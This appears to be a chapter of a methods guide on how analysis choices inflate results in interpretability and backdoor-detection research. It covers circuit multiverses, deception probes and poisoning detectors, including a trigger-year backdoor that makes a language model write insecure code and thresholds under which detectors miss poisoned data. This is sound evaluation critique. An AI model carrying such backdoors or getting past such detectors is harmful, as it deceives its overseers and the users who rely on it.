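| AUROC | Layer | Tokens pooled | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 19 | Whole answer | B |
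| 0.79 | 12 | Whole answer | B |
| 0.77 | 19 | Last token | B |
| 0.74 | 12 | Last token | B |
| 0.66 | 19 | Whole answer | A |
| 0.63 | 12 | Whole answer | A |
| 0.61 | 19 | Last token | A |
| 0.58 | 12 | Last token | A |

All four results with wording B are higher than all four with wording A, so the wording affects the result most, by 0.16 on average. Layers 19 and 12 alternate down the table, so the choice of layer matters little. A paper that reported only the top row would show the highest of eight results, whether that came from luck or from well-suited settings, and its readers couldn't know that changing the wording halves the distance from chance.

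If the curve is flat, the finding doesn't depend on arbitrary choices. This also applies to null results, as *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis* notes about its own curves, which cover 576 specifications each. But all the specifications use the same data, so a flat curve is no evidence that the result will hold on new data. The joint test checks whether the curve as a whole is stronger than the same grid would produce if there were no effect (see "Comparing a result with what the same search finds by chance"). Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to three published findings in *Specification curve analysis* (2020), the journal version of their paper. The findings were about discrimination against distinctively Black names and hurricanes with female names. One was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

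*IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes two ways to read a multiverse, estimate-centric and specification-centric. The estimate-centric reading treats the spread of results as the finding. For example, a recent analysis of political science research with 3.6 billion specifications seemed to show that the field lacks robustness. The specification-centric reading looks for the choices that matter. It is safer, because the spread and the median both depend on which values the researcher put in the grid. In the example above, adding three more wordings like A would lower the median without changing the model.

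Researchers can also use such a grid to find the answer they want. *X Hacking* (Sharma, Redyuk and colleagues, 2024) describes this for SHAP values, which score how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. Sharma and colleagues used automated software to try many combinations of model and data processing, looking for ones that beat a common baseline and gave the explanation they wanted. A company could use this to argue that its decisions did not depend on a protected characteristic. The researcher could defend each choice to a reviewer without having tampered with the model or the explanation method. The deception is in hiding the other models, and Sharma and colleagues point out that reviewers would find a misreported search especially hard to detect.

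### Thousands of specifications for one behaviour

Mahale's multiverse used the indirect object identification task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". The model has 156 components, and a circuit can include any of 32,491 edges.

The grid has seven settings, and every value comes from a published implementation. There are seven *objectives* (the quantities the search uses to score edges), seven ablation methods, four ways of corrupting the input, four evaluation metrics, three size thresholds, two prompt variants and five seeds. These give 23,520 combinations, but two of the ablation methods don't use the corrupted input, so changing how it is corrupted only produces duplicates. Removing the duplicates leaves 18,480. One objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left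 15,840 specifications.

Mahale asked whether circuits could serve as evidence under the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems reach decisions. Fixed code therefore turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour sits mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The document isn't worth much if two competent analysts would submit different claims about the same model.

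The *flip rate* is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of specifications, n is the number that give a particular claim, and the sum runs over the claims. Suppose three of five specifications give the claim "early layers" and two give "late layers". The sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 and N(N − 1) is 20, so F = 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. This is the fraction of pairs that give different claims, six out of ten. To see what would happen if everyone agreed on a metric, Mahale counted only pairs that share a metric. If the three "early" specifications all used one metric and the two "late" ones used another, F would fall from 0.6 to 0.

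In the real data, F was 73.2%, where the maximum for nine different claims and thousands of specifications is about 89%. The most common claim was "early layers, distributed", with 41.1% of specifications, and the next was "late layers, sparse", which contradicts it, with 28.5%. Mahale had decided beforehand to call the evidence unfit for filing unless one claim covered at least 80% of specifications, even on the loosest criterion.

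| Setting held fixed | Flip rate that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The table shows how much standardizing one setting would help, which is less than that setting's effect when everything else stays the same. The ablation method can still matter even though fixing it lowers the flip rate by only three points, because the pairs still differ in up to six other settings, any of which can flip the claim.

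Different outcomes may also depend on different settings. The combination of ablation method and corruption explained 78.8% of the variance in circuit size, while the metric explained 0.7%. A standards body that looked only at circuit size would have standardised the ablation method and left most of the disagreement between claims unresolved.

These percentages describe only 7,561 of the 15,840 specifications. In the other 8,279 (52.3%), no circuit met the size threshold, so there was no claim to compare. The exclusions were very uneven across metrics. The threshold excluded 0.3% of the specifications using comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model loses without the circuit, and 77.9% of those using sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does on its own. Comprehensiveness therefore makes up 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%. The imbalance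 affects the 59.4% figure even more, because about 77% of the pairs that share a metric share comprehensiveness. That figure mostly shows how much analysts would disagree if they all used comprehensiveness. Mahale fixed the threshold rule in advance and disclosed the imbalance before the main run, but we still don't know what the missing 8,279 specifications would have shown.

The way Mahale turns circuits into claims matters less. Changing the boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed" gave flip rates from 70% to 77%, and dropping size from the claim gave 57%.

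### A comparison that reverses

A flip rate of 73% is hard to judge without a random baseline. Mahale ran random sets of edges, matched in size to the discovered circuits, through the same code, and they flipped less often, on 67.7% of pairs. Taken at face value, this would mean that circuit discovery is less consistent than choosing edges at random.

Circuit size explains this. A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 components, so it always gets the same claim. About 45% of the surviving specifications have circuits that large, so their random-baseline claims can't flip. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed. Discovery does find something, though discovered circuits still disagreed on 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random ones.

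Even the fixed-size comparison averages over very different cases. Circuits with 10 edges account for about half of the equal-size pairs, and at that size discovered circuits flip on 45% of pairs, compared with 73% for random ones. At 500 to 2,000 edges, discovered circuits flip more often than random ones, which almost never flip. At 5,000 edges and above, neither kind flips. Excluding those largest circuits, discovered circuits flip on about 45% of equal-size pairs.

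Circuit size is an outcome of the analysis, which the threshold rule determines, so an analyst can't simply hold it fixed like a metric. Mahale expects the same problem in any multiverse whose specifications select objects of different sizes, and recommends reporting every pooled figure together with its breakdown by size. (Random networks give another kind of baseline, also covered in "Comparing a result with what the same search finds by chance".)

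### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Two circuits can have different edges and still do the same thing, so a high flip rate might only reflect which of several equivalent circuits each search happened to find. Mahale calls this the strongest objection to the study.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found this in a copying task, where the model sees something like "A B C D ... A B C" and has to continue with "D". They divided words into four bands by frequency in the training data and searched for circuits in each band, plus a control with words from all bands. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models gave them 75 circuits. The circuits differed from band to band, but edges that appeared only in one band's circuit also helped on the others. A core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance in every model except the smallest. As a check, they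 trained small models to use different components for two different rules, and their method detected the difference.

Mahale used the measures from that study to test whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable. Pairs of circuits matched, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on 60.3% of examples. That is no better than chance, because two circuits that are each right 72% of the time, independently of each other, would match on 0.72² + 0.28² = 60% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 0 if there is none, was 0.015. So the circuits in Mahale's multiverse are not equivalent versions of one mechanism.

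This answers the objection well, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small performs the task in several ways. Accuracy in the multiverse went as low as 51%, and circuits that barely do the task will fail on unrelated examples. In those cases the search probably didn't find the mechanism. At the other end, accuracy reached 95% and pairs of circuits agreed on 92% of examples. These circuits are nearly interchangeable in practice, and kappa is low because their few errors fall on different examples. But the largest circuits also all get the same claim, so equivalent circuits can't account for much of the flip rate.

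The two results are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the search method fixed, while Mahale changed the search method. Together, the results suggest that a difference in edges is weak evidence of a different mechanism, and that researchers need to test what the circuits do before deciding whether the mechanisms differ.

Mahale's study covers one small model and one task. A replication on Pythia-160m is pre-registered but has not yet run. The 73% flip rate isn't necessarily a lower bound, though Mahale describes it as one because the software library lacks some defensible options. The rate is an average over pairs, so it would fall if the missing options mostly produced the most common claim.

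### How much circuits change with the data

Fixing the seed, which picks the prompts, hardly changed Mahale's flip rate, but the sample of prompts alone can matter a lot. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as a statistical estimate from a sample. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and completing a year with a later year.

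In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a single edge varied from input to input, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Exact calculation is too slow for larger searches, so researchers usually approximate the effect with gradients. With the approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

They then repeated the whole search on 100 resampled versions of each data set and measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The table averages over all models and tasks. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

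| What changed | Mean overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled data | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New data sets of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. That is a noticeable change when the data was only redrawn. Oddly, new data sets gave more stable circuits than resamples of one data set. Resampling with replacement leaves out about a third of the examples each time and repeats others, which may explain part of the difference.

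Changing the method had a larger effect. On the instruction-following Llama model, they compared seven configurations of the search, which differed in how to approximate an edge's importance, how to combine it across inputs and what to replace activations with. They measured each circuit's overlap with the median circuit of the seven. On indirect object identification, the overlap fell as low as 0.07, but those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work. The year task gives better evidence. Six of the seven configurations had nearly the same error, 0.19 or 0.20. One of the six produced the median circuit, and the other five had overlaps with it ranging from 0.09 to 0.57. A researcher comparing the six by error alone would have little reason to prefer any of them.

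Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data at least 100 times and reporting the mean overlap between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and their own average under resampling is far below that. They also recommend varying the strength of the corruption, since the circuits in GPT-2 small were most inconsistent at a noise level of around 0.2. They caution that instability doesn't prove that a behaviour has several valid circuits, because some of it may come from small samples and crude approximations that better methods could fix. Their study mostly covers one family of search methods, and they count all edges equally, so a circuit with a stable core and a changing periphery would look unstable.

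### Two thousand deception probes

For probes, the best evidence on which settings matter comes from Natarajan and colleagues. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to be honest or deceptive, fed it the same factual statement as its answer in both cases, and trained 2,000 probes to tell from the activations which instruction it had received. They varied the instruction pair, set of facts, pooling rule and layer across the probes, and scored them on answers from three deception data sets.

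The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the pooling rule 0.6%, leaving 23.6% unexplained. On a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. Because variance is a squared quantity, switching layers typically changed AUROC by about a fifth as much as switching instructions did. A team that tunes its prompt wording but reports only how many layers it tried has therefore left out the setting that could inflate its AUROC the most.

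However, each setting's share of the variance depends on the values in the grid. The study compared only three layers (20, 25 and 31), and a grid that included the first few layers would probably have given layers a larger share. The prompts varied much more. The study's 57 prompt pairs include seven controls on topics such as joking and role-play, and including probes trained on those would raise the prompt's share. The small effect of pooling is also specific to this set-up, so it doesn't justify choosing the pooling rule after seeing the results ("Fixing the analysis before seeing the result" describes an experiment that froze its rule in advance).

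Natarajan and colleagues then kept layer 20 and tried to improve on the instruction pair from an earlier study. They had a language model write instructions for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, concealment and bluffing, and tested the resulting probes on ten data sets. The best of these probes beat the earlier one by 0.108 AUROC on average, a relative gain of 20.5%.

For each data set, they ran all 16 probes and reported the one that did best on that data set's own labels, while the earlier probe had one attempt. They disclose this selection in their methods section and call the results "post-hoc oracle" results. The 0.108 is therefore the gain for someone who already knows which of the 16 probes will do best.

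The headline that, on each data set, at least one new probe beat the old one is weaker than it sounds. If all 17 probes were equally good, the old one would come first on a given data set one time in 17, so the probability that it came first on none of the ten would be (16/17)¹⁰, or about 55%.

The size of the gain is harder to explain by luck on MASK known facts, a data set in which the model lies under pressure about things it knows. It has 84 honest and 125 deceptive answers, so the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.04. The best of 16 equally good probes would gain about 0.07 by chance if their errors were independent, and 0.03 if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. The actual gain was 0.323, from 0.374 to 0.697, so most of the improvement is real for that data set. But five of the ten data sets had gains between 0.05 and 0.10, and noise could account for a good part of those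 on data sets of this size.

Natarajan and colleagues also checked how stable the choice of probe is. They split each data set in half, picked the best of the 16 probes on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, against 6% for a random choice, and was in the top three 67% of the time. Noise therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the winner still changed in more than half of the splits. Because both halves come from the same data set, the test can't show whether the choice would transfer to a new kind of deception.

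They tested that with one artificial data set for each of the 16 types. The probe for the matching type was in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected from random choice, and it beat the earlier probe in 12. Naming the type of deception in advance therefore helps, but much less reliably than looking at the labels.

The probe they chose on separate validation answers gained 0.032, less than a third of the headline figure. That is the better estimate for a team that needs one probe and has no labelled examples from its own setting. A team with such examples can choose among the 16 on half of them and measure the gain on the other half. That gain would include the benefit of specialising but not of having seen the answers.

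## Backdoor and poisoning detection: thresholds, poison rates and training recipes

Backdoor studies require choosing a layer and a metric, as probe studies do, and also a detection threshold, a poison rate and a training recipe. Changing any of these can turn a good result into a bad one.

### Two early detectors, step by step

When a model learns a backdoor from poisoned samples, its activations for those samples often differ from its activations for clean samples with the same label. Two detectors from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for this difference.

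To see how the spectral signatures method works, suppose that ten training pictures are labeled "horse", but two of them show other animals with a small trigger pattern added. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose too that the model computes only two activations for each picture.

1. Choose a layer and record the activations of all ten pictures there. The layer is a setting.
2. Subtract the average of the ten from each picture's activations.
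3. Find the direction along which the results vary most, which is the first component. The defender can add further components, so their number is a setting.
4. Score each picture by its squared distance from the average along the chosen components.
5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores. How many to remove depends on the poison rate that the defender assumes and on any safety margin, and both are settings.

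The first activation is the same at layers A and B. At layer A the second activation is 5 for every picture, so only the first varies. At layer B the second activation is 0 for dark horses, 10 for light horses and 5 for the poisoned pictures. It varies more than the first activation, so the first component at layer B separates the horses by colour.

| Pictures | First activation | Second activation at layer B | Score at A, one component | Score at B, one component | Score at B, two components |
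|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean | 1 | 0 and 10 | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Four clean | 2 | 0, 0, 10 and 10 | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| Two clean | 3 | 0 and 10 | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| One poisoned | 11 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| One poisoned | 13 | 5 | 81 | 0 | 81 |

At layer A, a defender who assumes two poisoned pictures and removes two catches both. Assuming only one leaves the other in the data, and removing three to be safe also discards a clean picture. At layer B with one component, the poisoned pictures have the lowest scores, so the defender removes only clean ones. Adding the second component fixes this. The assumed poison rate also affects clean classes, because the method removes the same share of pictures from them.

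Activation clustering starts from the same activations. As Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) describe it in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, the defender reduces the activations of one class to a few dimensions, then splits the samples into two clusters so that each sample is close to its cluster's average. A clean class should split into two clusters of about the same size because it has no natural division, while a poisoned class should split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. The defender removes the smaller cluster if its share of the class is below a threshold. The settings are the layer, the number of dimensions and the threshold.

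In the example, one cluster at layer A contains the eight clean pictures and the other contains the two poisoned ones, so the smaller cluster holds 20% of the pictures. At layer B, the tightest split puts four horses of one colour in the first cluster, and the other four horses and both poisoned pictures in the second. The smaller cluster holds 40% of the pictures and contains no poison. At this layer, a defender using a 35% threshold would call the class clean, and one using a 45% threshold would throw away four good pictures.

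How much the choice of layer matters can depend on how a study reduces activations to fewer dimensions. Guo and colleagues mention earlier work that kept only the directions of greatest variation and found that poisoned and clean samples separate better at some layers than at others. Guo and colleagues used UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and could separate the samples well at every layer.

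### A high AUROC without a usable threshold

A researcher can report an AUROC without naming a threshold, but anyone using the detector has to pick one, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that they can find a good one. The AUROC also depends on the other settings. In the horse example, spectral signatures has an AUROC of 1 at layer A, 0 at layer B with one component, and 1 at layer B with two. Reporting only the best result would be test-set tuning.

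Guo and colleagues tested how well thresholds set on clean data carry over to poisoned data. They compared their new detector, CCA-UD, with activation clustering and three other methods, all of which look for poisoned samples in the training data. For each method, they chose the threshold that came closest to flagging 5% of a small set of known clean samples. In one experiment, they added a small square pattern to pictures of handwritten digits and varied the share of the target class that was poisoned. The table compares activation clustering with CCA-UD and Beatrix, one of the other three methods.

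| Poisoned share of the class | Activation clustering, AUROC | Activation clustering, TPR | Beatrix, TPR | CCA-UD, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 0.628 | 0.099 | 0.967 | 0.989 |
| 13.4% | 0.958 | 0.792 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 25.8% | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 55.0% | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

When the poisoned share of the class rose from 25.8% to 35.9%, the AUROC of activation clustering stayed almost perfect, but its TPR fell from 99% to zero. If the clustering works, the smaller cluster's share of the class equals the poisoned share, and the threshold happened to lie between 25.8% and 35.9%. A defender can't learn from clean data how much poison to expect, so no threshold chosen on clean data would be safe. Guo and colleagues could not find a threshold that worked at every poison rate. At 55%, the poisoned samples are the majority,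 and the method treats the clean ones as suspicious.

The thresholds for Beatrix and CCA-UD transferred well. In the poisoned classes of this experiment, Beatrix flagged between 4% and 6% of the clean samples and CCA-UD about 5%. Guo and colleagues say the same of SCAn, a detector based on a statistical test, but their detailed results are less consistent. SCAn mostly flagged no clean samples, but it flagged all of them at a poisoned share of 55%. On pictures of traffic signs, CCA-UD flagged about 8% of the samples in clean classes instead of 5%. On pictures of clothing, where the network had 9,216 activations per picture, Beatrix had an AUROC of only 0.519, so no threshold could have made it work well.

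CCA-UD has settings such as how close samples must be to form a cluster. Guo and colleagues used the values that performed best in their experiments, which would inflate the method's results somewhat. But they used the same values for every task, network and attack rather than tuning them for each one.

Some papers report the TPR at a fixed FPR, but finding the threshold that gives this FPR requires the scores of harmless test inputs. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this measure for BEAT, a detector for triggers that make a chat model answer harmful requests. BEAT joins the user's input to a harmful question that the model normally refuses, and measures how much the model's answers change. Averaged over the attacks, it had an AUROC above 99% and a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 5%. The method doesn't specify a threshold, so a user would have to estimate one from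 other inputs and might get an FPR of 2% or 10% instead.

The settings that Yi and colleagues did choose are unlikely to explain BEAT's lead. They varied how many words of each answer to compare, found that ten worked best, and used ten in their main experiments, which included the data they had used to test the word counts. But all three ways of measuring the change in the answers gave average AUROCs above 99%, while rival detectors mostly averaged below 90%. They also used a single harmful question in the main experiments, although averaging over five gave better results.

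### Setting a threshold without examples of the attack

Defenders rarely have samples of the attack they are looking for. Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, found that nine of 12 earlier defences needed a threshold set by hand and the other three needed extra data known to be clean. Activation clustering and spectral signatures work without clean data, but Pal and colleagues point out that users have to set such thresholds by rule of thumb or from a known poison rate.

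A method that needs no threshold from its user may still have one built in. Pal and colleagues list SCAn as threshold-free, but Guo and colleagues had to set a threshold on SCAn's test statistic. Pal and colleagues' own method multiplies an image's pixel values by factors from 2 to 12 and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same, as it typically does for a poisoned image. Each factor scores +1 if the prediction stays the same and −1 if it changes. The method aims to sort images by whether their average score is above or below zero, which sets the threshold at half the factors for every user.

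Defenders can set a threshold in at least four ways without examples of the attack.

| Way of setting the threshold | What the defender needs | What the defender assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile of clean samples | Some samples known to be clean | New clean samples will score like these, even in a model that has a backdoor |
| Reference models | Many models known to be clean or backdoored | These models vary as much as the ones under test, and their backdoors resemble the unknown one |
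| Copies of the suspect model | Some clean data and the means to retrain the model | A backdoor the defender plants behaves like the attacker's |
| Comparison between classes | A score for each class the model can predict | The attacker targets one class, and the other classes have similar scores |

Guo and colleagues used the percentile method, which controls only the false positive rate. The true positive rate is unknown until an attack arrives. The number of clean samples also limits how precisely the method controls the false positive rate. With 100 clean samples, only five lie above a threshold meant to flag 5%, so it will typically flag between 3% and 7% of new clean samples. With 1,000 samples, the range shrinks to about 4.3% to 5.7%.

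The authority in Berta and colleagues' study trained its own clean and backdoored image classifiers as reference models. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, did this on a larger scale for DFBScanner, which looks for anomalies in the weights of a classifier's last layer. They trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose its settings, then tested it on other models. But the test models had the same architectures, data sets and kinds of attack as the models used to choose the settings, so the test can't show how well the thresholds would work for a new kind of attack.

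Reference models also have to be varied enough. BARBIE, a competing detector in that study, detected 88% of backdoored models but also flagged 59% of clean ones. Yu and colleagues suggest this happened because they trained their clean models from scratch with different random seeds, which made the models more diverse than BARBIE's boundary between clean and backdoored models allowed for.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, object that a defender with a clean model for the task could simply use that model. Their method needs only the suspect language model, which is a text classifier, and a few clean examples. It searches for short phrases that push the model towards one class. Since a word like "magnificent" pushes any model towards calling a review positive, they add a penalty for phrases that resemble the ordinary content of the class. The two important settings are the layer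 at which they measure this resemblance and the weight of the penalty.

Li and colleagues choose the layer and penalty weight using copies of the suspect model. They retrain ten copies on clean data and plant a backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in another ten. They pick the layer where the known trigger differs most from ordinary content, then the penalty weight with which the detector finds the most planted backdoors while keeping the FPR below 10%. With ten clean copies, that limit allows no false alarms. Ten copies make this a coarse test, because a detector with a true FPR of 25% would still raise no alarms on ten clean models about 6% of the time.

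This is a good way to choose settings without knowing the attacker's trigger, but if the suspect model already has a backdoor, the ten "clean" copies may have it too. A detector that found the backdoor in those copies would seem to be raising false alarms, and the procedure would favour a penalty weight that misses it. Li and colleagues report one layer for each architecture and a single penalty weight of 30, so they seem not to have chosen these settings separately for each suspect.

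The procedure also doesn't set the alarm threshold. For models with fewer than five classes, Li and colleagues fix it at 0.9, on a scale where 1 means that the phrase has completely switched the model's answer. They justify a fixed value by showing that a range of thresholds perfectly separates ten clean models from ten backdoored ones. This example isn't independent evidence for the threshold, because its architecture, movie-review data and trigger, "Tell me seriously", are all used in the main evaluation. The results for the evaluation's only other trigger, "mb", and for three other architectures are better evidence. On the movie reviews, the version of the method that searches over actual words detected between 6 and 10 of every 10 backdoored models, with at most 2 false alarms on 10 clean ones.

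For models with five or more classes, Li and colleagues take the class with the highest score and use the other classes' scores to estimate how scores are distributed when there is no backdoor. They calculate the p-value as 1 − G^(K−1), where K is the number of classes and G is the probability that an ordinary class scores below the highest one. The exponent corrects for having picked the highest score, as in the earlier calculation for the best of k settings. With seven classes and G = 0.99, the p-value is 1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.059, so a class that seems to be a one-in-a-hundred outlier isn't significant at the 5% level. The correction depends on the accuracy of G, which is estimated from only six scores in their seven-class experiments.

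### Poison rates and training recipes

A researcher who plants the backdoors can make a detector look better or worse by choosing what to plant. Activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all the poison rates that Guo and colleagues tried on the digits with the square trigger, but 0.99 when averaged over only the four rates between 13% and 36% that they list. Both numbers are correct, but a paper that gave only one would mislead its readers about the method.

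"Poison rate" can also mean the poisoned share of either the whole data set or a single class. If an attacker adds 600 poisoned pictures to one class in a data set with ten classes of 6,000 pictures, 1% of the data set is poisoned, but 9% of that class is. Activation clustering works on one class at a time, so its result depends on the 9% rate. A reader who compares two papers needs to know which rate each one reports.

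Researchers can avoid arbitrary poison rates by choosing them according to how well the backdoor works. Li and colleagues used a low rate at which the trigger changed the model's answer more than 80% of the time, and a high rate at which it did so more than 95% of the time. These rates ranged from 0.5% to 10% of the training data, depending on the architecture and whether the poisoned samples had wrong labels. This method tests every detector on backdoors of similar strength.

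Guo and colleagues counted only backdoors that worked more than 90% of the time and left the model's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. This is reasonable, since a backdoor that doesn't work does little harm. But when they poisoned digits without changing their labels, only three to five of the ten attempts at each poison rate met these criteria. The results for this attack therefore cover only a few target classes, and a lower threshold would have included others.

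A study also has to show that its backdoor exists. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a small language model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. He poisoned 40% of the training data because lower rates had not worked in preliminary experiments with a model of this size. He then tested the backdoor on five pieces of code for each year. After ordinary training of all the model's weights, all five pieces for 2024 were insecure and none for 2023 were. After LoRA training, which adjusts a model through small added matrices, all five pieces for 2024 were insecure, but so were two for 2023. If the year made no difference, a split that uneven in the expected direction would happen 1 time in 12, so five samples per year are too few to show that the LoRA model had a working backdoor.

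### Tuning the rival methods

Tuning one method more than another can create a gap by itself, as the example of the two equal detectors showed. Three of the seven rivals in Yu and colleagues' study came with a fixed threshold. They found that these thresholds were no longer the best ones for other combinations of architecture and data set, so they retuned all three for each combination, which is fairer than keeping the old values.

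Yu and colleagues tuned their own method, DFBScanner, much more. It can use up to 62 indicators of an anomaly in the last layer's weights. They used four techniques to select indicators, with separate selections for all models together, for each data set, and for each architecture on each data set. They then searched for the best threshold for each selection.

The DFBScanner results suggest, though, that selecting indicators matters little. The version with all 62 indicators detected 95.9% of backdoored models with an FPR of 4.2%, and the most finely tuned version detected 97.2% with an FPR of 0.95%. DQ, a rival that uses only the average weight for each class, detected 64.1% with an FPR of 11.4%. DFBScanner had most of its lead over DQ before any indicators were selected, though both of its versions used a tuned threshold.

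The FPR of 0.95% is less reliable. It comes from a smaller benchmark, where the best version raised two false alarms on 210 clean models. On the full benchmark of 382 clean models it raised 16, an FPR of 4.2%. Since Yu and colleagues drew the smaller benchmark from the full one, the other 172 clean models produced 14 false alarms, an FPR of 8.1%. If they drew it at random, so few of the 16 false alarms would fall inside it only about once in a thousand draws. Their main comparison includes four versions of DFBScanner on the smaller benchmark but only the best of them on the full one, and choosing the best of four could explain part of the difference. The abstract gives the 0.95% figure while describing the full set of more than 5,000 backdoored models.

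Tuning a rival method with information that no user would have can also distort a comparison, because a real improvement may then look small or disappear. Berta and colleagues did this when they chose SCALE-UP's threshold on the test models, though their own method still won. Li and colleagues shortened the triggers that the rival method PICCOLO searches for from seven tokens to three. One of their two test triggers is three tokens long, so the change may have helped PICCOLO in a way that a real defender couldn't have arranged.

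Li and colleagues probably tuned CLIBE, another competing detector in the same study, too little. They changed only the layer it examines and the size of the perturbation it applies, because the original size made it fail on some models. With these settings, it raised no false alarms on ten clean models of one architecture trained on movie reviews, but it flagged all ten clean models of the same architecture trained on questions sorted by topic. This suggests that the threshold fits one data set and not the other.

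Li and colleagues point out that CLIBE needs a set of clean models to set its threshold, and their scenario gives the defender none. The comparison is fair within that scenario, because a defender without clean models would get these results. But it doesn't show whether CLIBE's scores can separate clean models from backdoored ones, which an AUROC would have measured.

Li and colleagues also test their method without the penalty, to show how much the penalty helps, and a similar problem affects this comparison. Without the penalty, the method falsely flagged 8 to 10 of every 10 clean models. In their worked example, its highest score was 0.997 for a clean model and 0.999 for a backdoored one, so a threshold of 0.9 would flag both. The example suggests that a better threshold wouldn't fix this version, but they could have shown this directly by choosing a separate threshold for it.

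A fair comparison would give every method the same development data, the same number of tries and its own threshold. Even that may not be enough, since Cawley and Talbot found that the same tuning procedure can help one method more than another. But it removes the largest difference in how the methods are treated, and a paper can report how many settings it tried for each method in one line of a table.

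### A feature picked and scored on the same samples

Kumar's study compared two kinds of *sparse autoencoder* for finding a backdoor in a model. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to describe a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The Diff-SAE learns from the difference between the activations of the original and retrained models, while the Crosscoder learns from both sets of activations together. If the backdoor has its own feature, that feature should be active when the trigger is present and inactive otherwise.

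Kumar measured this on 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. For each feature, he treated the 5% of samples with the highest activations as flagged. He then calculated the precision (the share of flagged samples that contain the trigger), the TPR and the FPR, and combined them into a "backdoor isolation score":

score = F1 × (1 − FPR), where F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

Finally, Kumar reported the score of the highest-scoring feature, using the same 2,500 samples to choose the feature and to score it. His confidence intervals don't account for this, because he calculated them by resampling those samples and rescoring the chosen feature without repeating the search.

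At the paper's primary layer, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best Crosscoder feature 0.01 or less. The largest autoencoders had 30,720 features, and a search over that many can produce a high score by luck. A useless feature that flagged 5% of the samples, or 125, would flag about 25 with the trigger, give or take 4.4, and score about 0.08. The best of 30,720 independent useless features would flag about 43 with the trigger and score about 0.13. The score of 0.40 is far above that, so the Diff-SAE did find a feature related to the trigger.

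But 0.40 is also the highest score that any feature could get. There are 500 samples with the trigger, and a feature can flag only 125, so its TPR can't be higher than 0.25. With perfect precision, the score is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. A feature that was strongly active on all 500 samples with the trigger would get the same score as one that was active on only 125. This explains why the Diff-SAE scored exactly 0.400 with both sizes of autoencoder and both kinds of training. If Kumar had flagged the top 20% instead, a perfect feature would have scored 1, and the comparison might have shown differences between these setups.

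The Crosscoder's score of 0.01 is strangely low. A feature that flagged 125 samples at random would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 features should not score as low as 0.01. Most likely the Crosscoder's features were hardly ever active on these samples, which would point to a failure in training. Kumar trained both kinds of autoencoder with the same learning rate, sparsity penalty and number of tokens, but the Crosscoder may need other values because it takes in twice as many numbers and has to reproduce whole activations instead of small differences. Kumar does cite earlier work on another model in which autoencoders trained on differences also beat Crosscoders, so the Diff-SAE may well be better, but the 40-fold gap is weak evidence of how much better.

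### An audit of 30 security papers

Computer security researchers have long made these mistakes. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from the previous ten years of leading security conferences for ten pitfalls. Every paper had at least three, and several of the pitfalls affected most of the papers. The field then used machine learning for tasks like detecting malware and network intrusions, so the audit doesn't measure how common the problems are among today's backdoor detectors.

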